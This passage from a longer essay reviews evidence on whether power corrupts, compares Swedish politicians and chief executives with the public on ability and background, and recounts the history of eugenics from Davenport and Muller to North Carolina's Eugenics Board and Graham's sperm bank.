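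*The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025) combined 1,712 results from studies of 269,534 people and found good support for the theory, which holds that power makes people bolder and lack of power makes them more cautious. The link between power and boldness was stronger than the link between lack of power and caution, and power affected behaviour more through people's feelings than through their thoughts. Tyler Sabey, who led the analysis, says in *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026) that power is linked to helping others and speaking up, but also to aggression, risky decisions and sexual harassment. He compares power to caffeine because he thinks it magnifies tendencies people already have. But a link with both helping and aggression doesn't prove that power makes kind people kinder and cruel people crueller. To test that, researchers would need to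 measure people's character before they gain power.

In *Does power corrupt or enable?*, DeCelles and colleagues (2012) used a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment to test whether the effect of power depends on moral identity, meaning how important being a moral person is to someone's self-image. When they felt powerful, people with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly, while those with a strong one acted less selfishly. Feeling powerful seemed to make people with a strong moral identity more alert to moral questions and those with a weak one less alert.

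This is more hopeful than Bendahan's finding that honesty gave no protection. The two may be compatible, since a person can score well for honesty without making morality central to their identity. But DeCelles and colleagues studied how powerful people felt, whereas Bendahan's leaders actually controlled other people's money, which is closer to holding office. Lamprinakos, a marketing researcher, reports that power can increase or reduce cheating depending on what people have just been thinking about.

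Actual power can also restrain people. Wei and Jiao (2025), in *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, combined 261 results from 154 papers. They found that having power loosens people's restraint by making them feel powerful, but also directly makes them hold back more. One plausible reason is that a real post, unlike an imagined one, brings duties and critics.

Keltner's theory suggests that power increases people's drive to act. In *Power leads to action because it releases the psychological brakes on action*, Pike and Galinsky (2020) argue instead that power weakens restraint by making failure seem less likely and other people's disapproval less visible. If they are right, advisers who point out these risks might restore some of that restraint, provided the leader listens.

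### Findings that failed to replicate

In many experiments on power, researchers asked people to recall a time when they had power, or to stand in a commanding posture, rather than giving them any. The researchers assumed that real power would have similar effects. Several well-known results of this kind have not held up.

Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported in 2006 that power makes people worse at seeing other people's points of view. In one test, people who had recalled having power were more likely to draw an E on their own foreheads that looked backwards to others. Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016) repeated part of this research across many laboratories in *Many Labs 3* and found no evidence that power affects perspective-taking. *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists the attempt as a failure. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017)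 repeated the forehead test in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1* and got an odds ratio of 0.85, where 1 means no effect. The margin of error ran from 0.55 to 1.33, so the results neither confirm the effect nor rule it out.

In *Embodying Power*, Garrison, Tang and Schmeichel tested "power posing" by asking 305 people to adopt expansive or contracted postures and then to bargain and gamble. They found no evidence that an expansive posture made people behave more powerfully.

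Some of these failures are better evidence of problems with the methods than of how power affects people. In two of the three experiments in *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, the standard exercises did not make people feel more powerful, so the experiments could not test the effects of that feeling. Lammers et al. suggest that recalling a time when they had power makes people feel powerful only if the memory comes easily. This is reasonable, since a student who struggles to remember having power may feel powerless. But defenders of the theory could also use this explanation to excuse almost any failure.

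*Power Increases Hypocrisy* reports that powerful people condemned cheating more than powerless people did but cheated more themselves. But when people held their power illegitimately, they judged themselves more strictly than they judged others. One of the three authors, Diederik Stapel, later admitted to inventing data in other papers. His co-author Joris Lammers has said that the investigating committee cleared this one. Independent researchers should still repeat the work before anyone relies on it.

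Taken together, published experiments on power provide some evidence of real effects. *Are many sex/gender differences really power differences?* examined 59 findings from these experiments. Real effects tend to produce many results well past the usual threshold for statistical significance, while selective reporting produces results that barely pass it. The 59 findings looked more like real effects, although any one of them could still be false.

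Still, the popular account overstates how much power corrupts people. An article in Fair Observer claims that powerful people are more likely to shoplift and take sweets from children, and that absolute power corrupts absolutely. But *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined studies of 14,871 people and found that feeling powerful for a short time had no significant overall effect on how much they helped others. The effect depended partly on whether other people could see them. In *Elevated power promotes prosocial behavior more than elevated status* (2025), people in powerful roles were more willing than people in merely prestigious ones to prevent harm or help others when doing so would hurt their own reputation.

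Results from workplaces are less reassuring. The management researcher Trevor Foulk and his colleagues made employees feel powerful on some days and not on others. On days when they felt powerful, employees reported treating their co-workers more abusively and being treated more rudely themselves. Because both measures were self-reported, power may have made the employees ruder, touchier or both.

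### Narrow winners in Zambia

The best evidence about real politicians points to a more favourable effect of holding office. Enemark, Gibson and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of holding office on the behavior of politicians*, invited Zambian politicians who had narrowly won or lost an election to play games that measured reciprocity, the habit of returning favours. Holding office made them more reciprocal. A simple version of Acton's dictum predicts the opposite, because a purely selfish person would not return favours.

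Politicians who reciprocate are not necessarily honest, though. They need reciprocity to bargain over laws and to look after the people who elected them, but also to deliver what a bribe has paid for. In *Measuring Corruption in the Field Using Behavioral Games*, Armand, Coutts and colleagues had citizens and political leaders in northern Mozambique play a game in which citizens could bribe leaders. Citizens sent bribes to leaders who had taken community money outside the game, and these leaders were likely to return the favour. The Zambian result therefore shows that office can teach people to reciprocate, but not that it makes them better people.

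Elections may also encourage reciprocity by making leaders grateful to the people who chose them. In a laboratory experiment by the economists Drazen and Ozbay, elected leaders showed more regard for others than appointed leaders did. Dalmia, Drazen and Ozbay later found that wanting to be re-elected may weaken this gratitude but does not remove it. Bendahan's leaders were chosen by chance and had nobody to thank, so elected leaders may behave less selfishly than his did.

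### Would a better person stay better?

In Bendahan's experiment, honest leaders started out less selfish, but gaining power seemed to affect them about as much as it affected other leaders. This suggests that an honest person would probably behave better than a dishonest one in the same post, but worse than she would with less power. So choosing better people helps, but their power still needs limits. However, the experiment had only 168 leaders and could easily have missed a modest protective effect of honesty. DeCelles's results give some reason to expect such an effect in people who care a great deal about being moral.

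Bendahan's leaders also had unusual freedom, because they were anonymous and faced no punishment from their followers or anyone else. Most office-holders have to worry about getting caught. In Uganda, a monitoring group scored local councillors' work every year and, for a randomly selected half, also presented the scores to voters at community meetings. Guy Grossman and Kristin Michelitch (2018) found that presenting the scores publicly improved the councillors' performance, but only outside their parties' strongholds. Publicity seems to have mattered only where councillors had some reason to fear losing their seats.

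A custodian would be harder to restrain because the people most affected would not have been born and, like Bendahan's followers, could not vote, complain or return a favour. Bendahan's leaders took money, but a custodian might be tempted to impose his own idea of a good human being, and might sincerely believe he was being generous. Experiments with money cannot show how far power would strengthen that temptation. People already alive, such as judges or rival officials, would have to be able to stop him before the children were conceived.

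## How leaders compare with the people they lead

Some of the filters described above favour ability, while others favour vanity, obedience or luck, so theory alone cannot predict what kind of people end up in charge. Sweden has unusually good data for comparing leaders with the public. For decades its army tested nearly every young man, long before any of them entered parliament or ran a company.

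### Swedish politicians

In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) linked the army's results to tax, school and family records for the whole population, and to a list of everyone who ran for a municipal council or the national parliament between 1982 and 2010. More than 200,000 people ran, and about 50,000 of them won a seat.

About 90% of men born between 1951 and 1980 took the army's tests, most of them at 18. A written test of reasoning gave each man a cognitive score from 1 to 9, similar to an IQ. Men who scored at least 5 then talked to a psychologist, who gave them a leadership score, also from 1 to 9, for qualities such as social maturity, persistence, initiative and calm under stress. High scores led to better postings, so the men had a reason to try. The researchers also gave both men and women an earnings score, which compares their earnings with those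 of similar workers, as in the study of Swedish gender quotas.

| | Cognitive score (men) | Leadership score (men) | Earnings score | Father's income percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 5.1 | 5.3 | 0.05 | 52 |
| Stood for a council and lost | 5.6 | 5.6 | 0.18 | 50 |
| Councillors | 6.0 | 5.9 | 0.55 | 51 |
| Mayors | 6.4 | 6.5 | 0.97 | 52 |
| Members of parliament | 6.7 | 6.8 | 1.33 | 60 |

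Average ability rises with every step up in office. On the cognitive test, the average member of parliament (MP) scored 0.84 standard deviations above the average man, equivalent to an IQ of about 113 and higher than about 80% of men. If MPs' scores vary as much as other men's, roughly one MP in five scored below the average man.

Sweden has 349 MPs and about seven million adults, so about one adult in 20,000 is an MP. The selection formula gives an expected lead of 0.84 if cognitive ability correlates only about 0.2 with whatever gets people into parliament. With a correlation that low, ability helps, but other things must matter much more.

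MPs also scored lower on the cognitive test than people in several other professions. In 2011 doctors averaged 7.4 and MPs 6.4. University economists and political scientists also outscored MPs on that test, but scored much lower on leadership. Mayors had the same average scores as the chief executives of companies with 25 to 249 employees, who earned about 50% more.

### Merit or family

Family privilege, which can provide good schooling and useful introductions, does not fully explain why politicians score higher than the public on measures of ability. Dal Bó and colleagues compared politicians with their own siblings, who share the same family background, and found that councillors still scored higher. Their lead over their siblings was 70% as large as their lead over the public on the cognitive test, and 78% as large on leadership.

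The politicians' parents were also surprisingly ordinary. In 1979 the fathers of future councillors had almost the same spread of incomes as other men, whereas the fathers of future doctors and chief executives were much richer. The councillors' fathers had such varied incomes partly because the parties drew on different families. Conservative councillors tended to have well-off fathers, Social Democrats had fathers on middling incomes, and Centre Party councillors had poorer fathers, who were often farmers.

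MPs resemble the public less closely in class background. About 24% of MPs had a father in the highest occupational class, compared with 10% of the public, and 31% had a father who was a manual worker, compared with 51% of the public.

Swedes from the richest quarter of families scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on the cognitive test than those from the poorest quarter. But councillors from the poorest quarter outscored other people from the same background by 0.50 standard deviations, compared with 0.39 for councillors from the richest quarter. As a result, councils that drew more heavily on the upper classes were only slightly cleverer than those that recruited more from poorer families.

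*Political selection and the path to inclusive meritocracy* (2017), by the same researchers, compares Swedish elections with the lotteries of ancient Athens. A lottery would produce politicians with the public's mix of family backgrounds and its average ability. Swedish elections produce politicians with a similar mix of backgrounds but much higher average ability.

### Why the pessimistic models fail in Sweden

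These results contradict models in which able people avoid politics because they have better-paid work or expect someone else to serve. Swedish politicians earned more than average before they took office, so they had more income to lose, and most councillors receive only a fee for each meeting.

Pay made some difference. Top local politicians were more able where mayors earned more relative to other residents, and politicians from occupations in which pay rises steeply with age stood out less from their colleagues. But even in parties with almost no chance of winning a full-time post, politicians were considerably smarter than their neighbours. Many must have served because they cared about policy or enjoyed the work. In the models, this motivation was either absent or no stronger in able people than in others.

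Parties also seem to have screened their candidates well. On average, the person at the top of a party's list was abler than those in each position below, and the pattern appeared stronger where elections were close. A party can recruit people who are well above average and still pass over better ones, so this is compatible with the evidence that mediocre Swedish party leaders surrounded themselves with mediocre men.

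The study cannot show whether politicians are good people. The leadership score is based on four of the Big Five traits and leaves out agreeableness, the one closest to kindness, so a dishonest man who is calm, persistent and sociable could score very well. The army also did not test wisdom, and a man who is clever at 18 may still have poor judgement at 50.

Conditions in Sweden may also favour the selection of able politicians. Education is free, campaigns cost candidates almost nothing, and mayors earn more than about 95% of Swedes. Even there, only a quarter of mayors were women, and fewer than 3% were born abroad, compared with 14% of adults. The study shows that democracy doesn't have to select the less able, but it doesn't show that parliaments elsewhere do as well.

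### Swedish chief executives

Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, used the same army tests to study 26,000 men who ran Swedish companies between 2004 and 2010. They compared them with 1.3 million other men on cognitive ability, the psychologists' assessment of personality, and height. The median chief executive of a large company, meaning one with assets of more than about $1.3 billion, did better than these shares of the male population:

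| Measure | Share of men below him |
|---|---|
| Height | 74% |
| Cognitive ability | 83% |
| Personality assessment | 92% |
| All three combined | 95% |
| Income | 99.9% |

Fewer than one in five of these executives were in the top 5% for cognitive ability. Personality predicted who became a chief executive better than intelligence did. Height also predicted it, with an extra centimetre equivalent to about 0.9 IQ points. Height may partly reflect a healthy childhood, but it seems unlikely to help anyone run a company, so boards may again have been responding to appearances.

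More than 60,000 men had a better combination of the three traits than the median large-company chief executive. Many had chosen other careers, such as medicine or engineering, but about 18,000 were managers, which is over a hundred times the number of large-company chief executives. These executives are well above average on these traits, but they are not the best available.

Chief executives' pay is much more exceptional than their traits. Those at large companies earned about twelve times as much as other men, and the three traits accounted for only about a tenth of the premium. Boards may be paying for skills that the army did not test, such as experience or knowledge of an industry. The figures fit equally well with a large role for luck and connections, which Adams and colleagues could not measure. Heirs who ran family firms had cognitive scores about half a standard deviation below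 those of chief executives in non-family companies.

### What politicians report about themselves

Comparisons of character are much weaker than comparisons of ability. Armies have tested recruits' ability but not their honesty, so most researchers have relied on what politicians say about themselves.

Schumacher and Zettler (2019), in *House of Cards or West Wing?*, gave 239 candidates for the Danish parliament a questionnaire based on HEXACO, a model of personality that adds honesty-humility to traits similar to the Big Five. The candidates rated themselves much higher on honesty-humility, which includes sincerity, fairness and modesty, than ordinary citizens did. They also rated themselves as more outgoing, agreeable, conscientious and open to experience.

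These answers are weak evidence against the old complaint about politicians, because such questionnaires are as easy to fake as tests of malevolence, and candidates for office have more practice than most people at describing themselves favourably. More experienced politicians rated themselves higher in honesty-humility than novices did, which could mean that dishonest politicians drop out, that holding office improves people, or that politicians learn to give more favourable answers.

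In other surveys too, politicians are unusual, particularly in being outgoing. Christian Jarrett describes one by Richard Hanania in *US politicians differed from the public* (2017). Hanania emailed a questionnaire to thousands of American state politicians and compared the 278 who replied with 2,586 members of the public of similar ages. The two groups differed on all five of the main personality traits. But the politicians who replied may have been more agreeable or conscientious than those who didn't. Even a Danish survey that reached most municipal politicians got replies from only 53% of them, according to *Do birds of a feather flock together?* (Florczak, Ludeke and colleagues, 2020).

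Experiments in which politicians can lie without getting caught give better evidence of their honesty. Katharina Janezic and Aina Gallego (2020) asked 816 Spanish mayors whether they wanted a report on a survey's findings, then told them to toss a coin to decide whether they would get it. Roughly two-thirds said they had won the toss, which implies that about a third of those who lost it lied. The liars also seemed more likely to win re-election. But Janezic and Gallego did not give ordinary Spaniards the same test, so their experiment doesn't show whether mayors are less honest than their voters.

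### What experts think of strongmen

Experts have a much lower opinion of politicians than politicians have of themselves. *The peculiar personality of strongmen* (Nai and Toros, 2020) collected ratings of 157 candidates in 81 elections around the world from more than 1,800 scholars. About six experts rated each candidate on eight traits, using a scale from 0 to 4. On average, the candidates scored highest for narcissism. Emmanuel Macron, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump all scored above 3.5 on that trait.

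Nai and Toros compared 14 elected leaders whom the press commonly calls autocratic, including Putin, Trump, Viktor Orbán and Narendra Modi, with the other 143 candidates.

| Trait | Strongmen | Other candidates | Other right-wing candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 3.05 | 2.15 | 2.55 |
| Narcissism | 3.39 | 2.77 | 2.99 |
| Machiavellianism | 2.83 | 2.18 | 2.45 |

The gap in psychopathy is very large, about 1.2 standard deviations. (Nai and Toros report 0.67, but they used a formula meant for groups of equal size.) The gap shrinks by nearly half when the comparison is with other right-wing candidates. This could mean right-wing politicians are more callous, or that the experts, who leaned slightly left, judged them more harshly.

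The ratings are also somewhat circular. The experts judged these leaders without personality tests, mainly from their public behaviour. Leaders who threaten journalists and jail opponents get called autocrats for it, and experts will naturally rate them as callous for the same behaviour. The study supports the claim that informed observers see strongmen as nastier than other politicians, but it cannot show how either group compares with the public, because the experts rated only politicians.

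### Psychopaths in management

People often say that 3% of managers are psychopaths, compared with 1% of the public. According to *The Psychologist*, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, this comparison comes from a single study, and perhaps the clearest further support is *Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010).

Paul Babiak, a consultant to seven American companies, assessed 203 people, mostly managers and executives, whom the companies had picked for management training. He used the Psychopathy Checklist, which an assessor scores from 0 to 40 based on an interview and other information. Eight people (3.9%) reached 30, the usual threshold for psychopathy, but 80% of the group scored 3 or less, which indicates hardly any psychopathic traits. The group's average was slightly lower than that of a community sample, but a few people with extreme scores set the group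 apart.

This is a weak basis for a claim about managers in general. Neither the companies nor the managers they chose for training were a random sample, and Babiak did all the scoring, after talking to the managers' bosses and subordinates. Even if the 203 managers had been a random sample, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between about 2% and 8%. The comparison with the community sample is also weak. After the researchers converted the scores to a shorter version of the checklist, 3% of the managers were above the threshold, compared with 0.2% of the community sample, which was one person out of 514.

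The choice of benchmark matters even more. Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, combined 15 studies of 11,497 people and estimated that 4.5% of adults are psychopaths. With the full Psychopathy Checklist, the estimate was only 1.2%. Managers look slightly less likely than the public to be psychopaths by the first figure, and three times as likely by the second. The second is the fairer comparison because it comes from the same test that was used on the managers, although the review includes Babiak's managers in its data. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* mentions published figures of 6%, 12% and 21% for some groups.

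If psychopathy helped people rise, it should be more common at the top of a company than in the middle. Babiak and colleagues found no relationship between psychopathy and rank, but *Leaders without ethics in global business* (Boddy, Ladyshewsky and Galvin, 2010) found more psychopathy at senior levels among 346 white-collar workers. *The Dark Triad in Managers* (Tomilovskiy and Konovalova, 2026) also reported that dark traits were strongest among the most senior managers, but its sample of 30 people is far too small to settle the question.

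Babiak also found that colleagues and bosses rated managers with high psychopathy scores well on communication and strategic thinking, but very poorly on teamwork and managing others. These managers had worse performance reviews too. Yet several had reached senior posts, and their companies still considered some of them future leaders. This fits the broader evidence that psychopathic tendencies slightly help people become leaders but slightly hurt them once they lead. However, Babiak had heard the colleagues' opinions before he scored anyone, so those opinions may have influenced his scores.

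### Class, wealth and education

Politicians usually differ from voters more in social position than in personality. This is true even in Sweden, where politicians had typical parents but were more likely than other people to be high earners.

Nicholas Carnes and Eric Hansen reported in 2024 that 116 of the roughly 7,400 state legislators in the United States, or 1.6%, worked mainly in manual, service or clerical jobs outside politics. About half of American workers hold such jobs. Nearly every member of Congress has a university degree, compared with about four in ten adults. In Britain, the Sutton Trust, a charity that studies social mobility, found that 23% of the MPs elected in 2024 had gone to private schools, compared with about 7% of the population, and that about nine in ten had been to university.

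The gap in wealth is especially large in India, where candidates must declare their assets. The Association for Democratic Reforms, an Indian campaign group, found that 504 of the 543 winners in the 2024 general election had at least ten million rupees, or about $120,000. Candidates must also declare any criminal cases against them, and 251 of the winners (46%) had at least one. Some of these charges are minor or politically motivated, and they don't establish guilt. But the share is far higher than any plausible figure for the Indian public, which is a strong reason not to generalise from Sweden.

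Class can affect what politicians do. Tom O'Grady (2019) found that British Labour MPs from working-class occupations were more likely than career politicians to oppose their own party's welfare cuts in the 1990s and 2000s. A parliament of graduates could have a similar blind spot about heredity. Its members might assume that children should above all be clever, because cleverness got most of them into parliament.

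### Whether it matters who leads

These differences would matter less if leaders had little influence on events. Their influence is hard to measure because countries often change leaders when things are going badly, and a new leader may get credit for a recovery that would have happened anyway.

In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken tested whether national leaders affect economic growth. They studied 57 leaders since the Second World War who died in office from illness or accidents. The timing of such deaths has nothing to do with the economy, so if leaders made no difference, growth should change no more after these deaths than at other times. They found that it changed noticeably more. They estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than another raises growth by 1.5 percentage points a year. Over ten years, that would make a country about 16% richer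 than it would otherwise have been.

A leader's death had a detectable effect on economic growth in autocracies but not in democracies. The effect was strongest where autocrats had no political parties or legislature to contend with. This supports the worry that a cruel or foolish dictator can do enormous damage, although growth is a narrow measure and a ruler can achieve it while murdering his opponents. It also doesn't mean that we can identify good autocrats from their records, since a country may grow quickly under a bad ruler because oil prices rise or a war ends.

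In a later study, *Hit or Miss?* (2009), Jones and Olken compared assassination attempts that killed a leader with attempts that failed, since whether an attempt succeeds is often a matter of luck. Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after a failed attempt on one. So individual autocrats can affect a country's institutions as well as its income.

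Researchers disagree about whether more educated leaders govern better. Timothy Besley, José Montalvo and Marta Reynal-Querol (2011) studied leaders' departures from office and concluded that countries grow faster under more educated leaders. Nicholas Carnes and Noam Lupu disputed this in *What Good Is a College Degree?* (2016). They examined national leaders across many countries, members of the US Congress who had won close elections, and Brazilian mayors whom the government had randomly audited. Leaders with degrees did not preside over more prosperous countries, pass more bills or win more votes, and they were no less likely to be corrupt.

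Carnes and Lupu give good grounds for ignoring a candidate's diploma, but a degree is an imperfect sign of ability, so their findings are not grounds for ignoring ability itself. In Sweden, years of schooling correlated 0.51 with the army's cognitive score and only 0.30 with its leadership score. Tests of ability also have limits. Among Swedish chief executives, the army's scores were somewhat related to pay and company size, but explained very little about how the executives ran their companies.

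Jones and Olken's results suggest that a leader's personal qualities matter most where nobody can overrule him. Swedish parties and voters have chosen politicians who are more intelligent than average, but intelligent people can still make terrible decisions about other people's lives. No country has yet shown it can reliably select leaders for kindness or good judgement.

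## Scientists, officials, celebrities and committees as designers of people

Sweden passed its first sterilisation law in 1934, and over the next four decades doctors sterilised about 63,000 people, many under pressure from officials. The army's tests cover a later generation of politicians, but nothing suggests that those who passed this law were unusually stupid or cruel. People who control others' reproduction can do harm without having a bad character, because they may be wrong about heredity or have too much power over people who cannot refuse them. Scientists, officials, businessmen and committees have all had some say over heredity since 1900, and their records give some idea of whether bad character, error or excessive power did the most damage.

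### Davenport's science

The biologist Charles Davenport never held public office, but Marks, in *The Eugenics Page*, calls him the most influential American geneticist of the early twentieth century. Davenport founded the Carnegie Institution's genetics laboratories at Cold Spring Harbor, then persuaded Mrs E. H. Harriman, a railway magnate's widow, to pay for a Eugenics Record Office there. In *Heredity in Relation to Eugenics* (1911), he urged young people to "fall in love intelligently" and wanted the state to control reproduction by people it considered mentally incompetent.

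Davenport judged people by traits he thought single genes controlled. Single genes do cause some diseases, such as Huntington's, but he extended the idea to poverty and feeble-mindedness, and even thought naval officers inherited a love of the sea. His fieldworkers collected family histories and often diagnosed relatives from what other people said about them. Haney's *Model Heredity* describes how Davenport promoted these studies as proof that bad heredity threatened the nation's health.

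Indiana passed the first American sterilisation law in 1907, and Washington and California followed two years later. Harry Laughlin, who managed the Record Office, then wrote a model law. According to *Kallmann Syndrome*, those considered for sterilisation included people who were feeble-minded, insane, epileptic, alcoholic, blind, deaf, deformed or simply poor. Another 18 states passed laws after Laughlin published his proposal, which also served as a model for Nazi Germany.

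Other scientists were slow to object. Science for the People's *A History of Eugenics in the Class Struggle* lists four members of the National Academy of Sciences who supported the eugenics movement before 1915, including the geneticist T. H. Morgan. Some of them later turned against it. In 1935 a committee appointed by the Carnegie Institution found the Eugenics Record Office's records unfit for research on human genetics. The office closed at the end of 1939, but by then the eugenics laws no longer depended on its research.

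Davenport's main fault seems to have been ignorance, made worse by confidence. But he also tried to silence a critic who knew better.

### Muller's objections

Hermann Muller, a geneticist who had shown that X-rays cause mutations and later won a Nobel Prize for it, attacked American eugenics in a paper at an international eugenics congress in New York in August 1932. Davenport had tried to block the paper, according to Carlson (2009) in *Hermann Joseph Muller*.

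Indiana University Libraries' description of Muller as an advocate of strictly voluntary methods fits his later proposals. But in *The Dominance of Economics over Eugenics* (Muller, 1932), he called the sterilisation of "imbeciles" unquestionable, although he expected it to achieve little. Many eugenists thought that a single recessive gene caused most imbecility. He pointed out that, if they were right, sterilising everyone affected would take about ten generations to halve their number.

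The reason is that people have a recessive condition only if they inherit the gene from both parents, so healthy people carry most of the copies. Suppose that a fraction *q* of all copies of the gene are the harmful kind. Then *q*² of people have the condition, and after *n* generations in which none of them have children, the fraction falls to

*q* / (1 + *nq*)

If one person in 600 has the condition, *q* is about 0.041 and healthy carriers outnumber affected people by about 47 to one. Halving the number of affected people then takes ten generations, or about 250 years.

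Muller also argued that eugenists were misreading intelligence tests. Studies of foster children, and of identical twins reared apart, suggested that ordinary differences between homes in the same social class changed a child's IQ by 6 to 8 points. The homes of professionals and day labourers differed several times as much, so he expected environment alone to produce gaps of 15 or 20 points between classes, about what the tests showed. He concluded there was no scientific basis for calling poorer classes or other races genetically less intelligent. His extrapolation was rough, but legislators in 1932 could have known from it how weak the case for their laws was. The New York Times' *Holds Capitalism Bars Eugenic Goal* (1932) reported his argument the next day.

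The newspaper's headline was "Leader of Finance or Politics Mentally Akin to Gangster". Muller had indeed argued that captains of industry, generals, politicians and successful gangsters were psychologically similar, and that scrupulous and generous people tended to be left behind. His only evidence, the lives of eminent financiers, has the same weakness as Acton's list of wicked rulers.

Another part of Muller's argument does not depend on leaders being worse than anyone else. Those in power, he wrote, "will idealize their own characteristics", particularly the ones that brought them to power. If American businessmen took up eugenics, they would want to breed better businessmen, "who could see us through bigger and better depressions". They would also include "sportsmen of the type who symbolized the predatory life" and "slap-stick and slush artists to keep us harmlessly amused". In this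 passage the ruling class chooses celebrities as models because they resemble it or are harmless, not because the public adores them. Muller thought none of this would happen, because people under capitalism could not afford to have children for the good of the race.

### North Carolina's Eugenics Board

In 1933 North Carolina's supreme court struck down the state's sterilisation law because it gave people no notice or hearing. The legislature passed a new law the same year and created a Eugenics Board of five officials: the commissioner of public welfare, the secretary of the state board of health, the attorney general and the chief doctors of two state institutions. They sat on the board because of their other jobs, and voters did not choose them for it.

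The board could order the sterilisation of people who were "feeble-minded", epileptic or mentally ill. The heads of institutions could petition for a sterilisation, and so could county welfare officials, which put people who had never been in an institution at risk. The petition included a family history and usually an IQ score, and a score of 70 or below normally counted as proof of feeble-mindedness. The person named in the petition had a right to a hearing and could appeal to a court, but few did. The board generally decided from written summaries without meeting the person, and it approved more than nine in ten petitions.

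A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that a board is careless, since officials might submit only strong cases. But this board's cases were often weak, and the commissioner of public welfare judged petitions from welfare officials. In 1968 the board accepted the claim that Elaine Riddick, a 14-year-old Black girl who had become pregnant through rape, was feeble-minded, and approved her sterilisation. Her grandmother, who could not read, had marked the consent form with an X.

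North Carolina sterilised about 7,600 people between 1929 and 1974. About 85% were women or girls. Most were sterilised after 1945, when many other states were abandoning the practice. In the 1960s, more than 60% of the people sterilised were Black, compared with about a quarter of the state's population. Gregory Price, William Darity and Rhonda Sharpe (2020) studied the years from 1958 to 1968 and found that counties with a larger share of Black residents had higher sterilisation rates. They found no such pattern for any other racial group.

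The historian Johanna Schoen, who got access to the board's records, found that some women had asked for sterilisation. Doctors often refused to sterilise healthy women who wanted no more children, so a poor woman might accept the label "feeble-minded" to get the operation. These women were exceptions, but they show that an official's power to refuse can also do harm.

The state's governor apologised in 2002, after the *Winston-Salem Journal* published a series about the programme. In 2013 the legislature set aside $10 million for survivors, which made North Carolina the first state to compensate them. About 220 people, or about 3% of those sterilised, qualified and received roughly $45,000 each. The number was small partly because most of those sterilised had died, and partly because people sterilised by county officials or doctors without the board's approval did not qualify.

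North Carolina's board used IQ tests for much the same purpose as the school examinations in Russell's forecast, though it did not target rebels, as he had feared officials would. Its members also fit his description of average officials. They were established professionals who probably thought they were preventing misery and saving public money. Wealthy backers encouraged them. From 1947 the Human Betterment League, which the hosiery magnate James Hanes and the soap heir Clarence Gamble helped to found, distributed pamphlets praising the programme.

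Britain's eugenists were as eminent as America's and made similar mistakes about heredity, but in 1931 the House of Commons refused to let a bill for voluntary sterilisation proceed, and Britain never had a sterilisation programme. This suggests that mistaken beliefs did mass harm only where officials had the legal power to act on them. But character and knowledge also mattered, since a kinder board with the same power could have rejected the petition about Riddick, and a better-informed one would have distrusted the IQ scores.

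### Muller's heroes

Muller continued to support eugenics. In *Out of the Night*, published in the mid-1930s, he proposed inseminating large numbers of women with the semen of outstanding men. Faherty's *The quest to breed gifted children* mentions Newton, Leonardo da Vinci, Beethoven and Marx among Muller's examples. Muller also named Lenin, whose child he supposed many women would be proud to bear. He repeated his warning about celebrities in the book. He thought a society like America's would choose men such as the preacher Billy Sunday, the film star Rudolph Valentino and even the gangster Al Capone.

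Muller's own choices were open to the same criticism. He was a scientist with communist sympathies, and he wanted more scientists and communists. After the war, he dropped Marx and Lenin from his examples and added Lincoln and Einstein. If his plan had gone ahead in the 1930s, thousands of Lenin's children might have reached adulthood at about the time Muller lost his enthusiasm for Lenin.

Muller tried to put the plan into practice in the Soviet Union, where he had moved and where he expected a classless society to judge human worth fairly. He had warned that rulers idealise themselves, but had exempted socialist rulers. Carlson reports that a colleague there, the geneticist Solomon Levit, advised him to appeal to Stalin directly, so in 1936 Muller sent Stalin a long letter and a translation of the book. *Human genetics in troubled times and places* says that Stalin was appalled and that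 the letter set off the destruction of Soviet genetics. The claim about the letter's effect seems too strong, because the plant breeder Trofim Lysenko was already leading a campaign against genetics. The police arrested Levit, who was later executed, and Muller left to join the Republican side in the Spanish Civil War.

By the time Muller returned to eugenics in the late 1950s, he wanted the users of a sperm bank to choose the donors. Time's *Frozen Fatherhood* reports that he imagined couples leafing through a catalogue for men of high character, intelligence and sound physique, or perhaps with musical talent or "aptness at repartee". He said in a speech that "dictation, whether by politicians, physicians or geneticists, would tend to be self-defeating". But somebody would still have to decide which men appeared in the catalogue, and *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* notes that critics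 asked who would have the authority to decide. Muller was still not an egalitarian, and said in the same speech that treating every life as equally sacred was incompatible with human progress and even survival.

### Graham's sperm bank

Robert Graham, who had made a fortune from shatterproof plastic spectacle lenses, turned Muller's idea into a real catalogue of donors. According to Salon (2005), he believed prosperity had reversed human evolution by letting "half-wits" multiply. Muller refused to endorse the bank Graham was planning. He wanted donors to be cooperative as well as clever, and thought no eugenics was better than bad eugenics. After Muller died in 1967, Graham still named the bank the Hermann J. Muller Repository for Germinal Choice.

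The press discovered the bank in 1980 and called it the Nobel Prize sperm bank. Only three Nobel laureates donated, and none fathered a child through it, according to Faherty. One was William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor who claimed that Black people were genetically inferior. He had proposed paying people with IQs below 100 to be sterilised, according to Washington Monthly's *Who's Your Daddy* (2005). Muller's widow asked Graham to remove her husband's name. Other laureates would not donate, so Graham turned to younger men who were clever, athletic and handsome.

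He did not check donors' claims very carefully. One donor said he had an IQ of 160, then told the journalist David Plotz that he had made it up, according to Bibliofiles' *The Genius Factory* (2006), a reader's account of Plotz's book. Plotz contacted 30 of the children and thought them gifted on the whole but not extraordinary.

About 200 children were born before the sperm bank closed in 1999. Graham had planned to study them but never did, so the effect of his selection is unknown. The 30 children in Plotz's account are poor evidence because families with happy or remarkable stories may have been more willing to talk, and because parents who seek out a genius's sperm probably also do more to encourage their children's learning.

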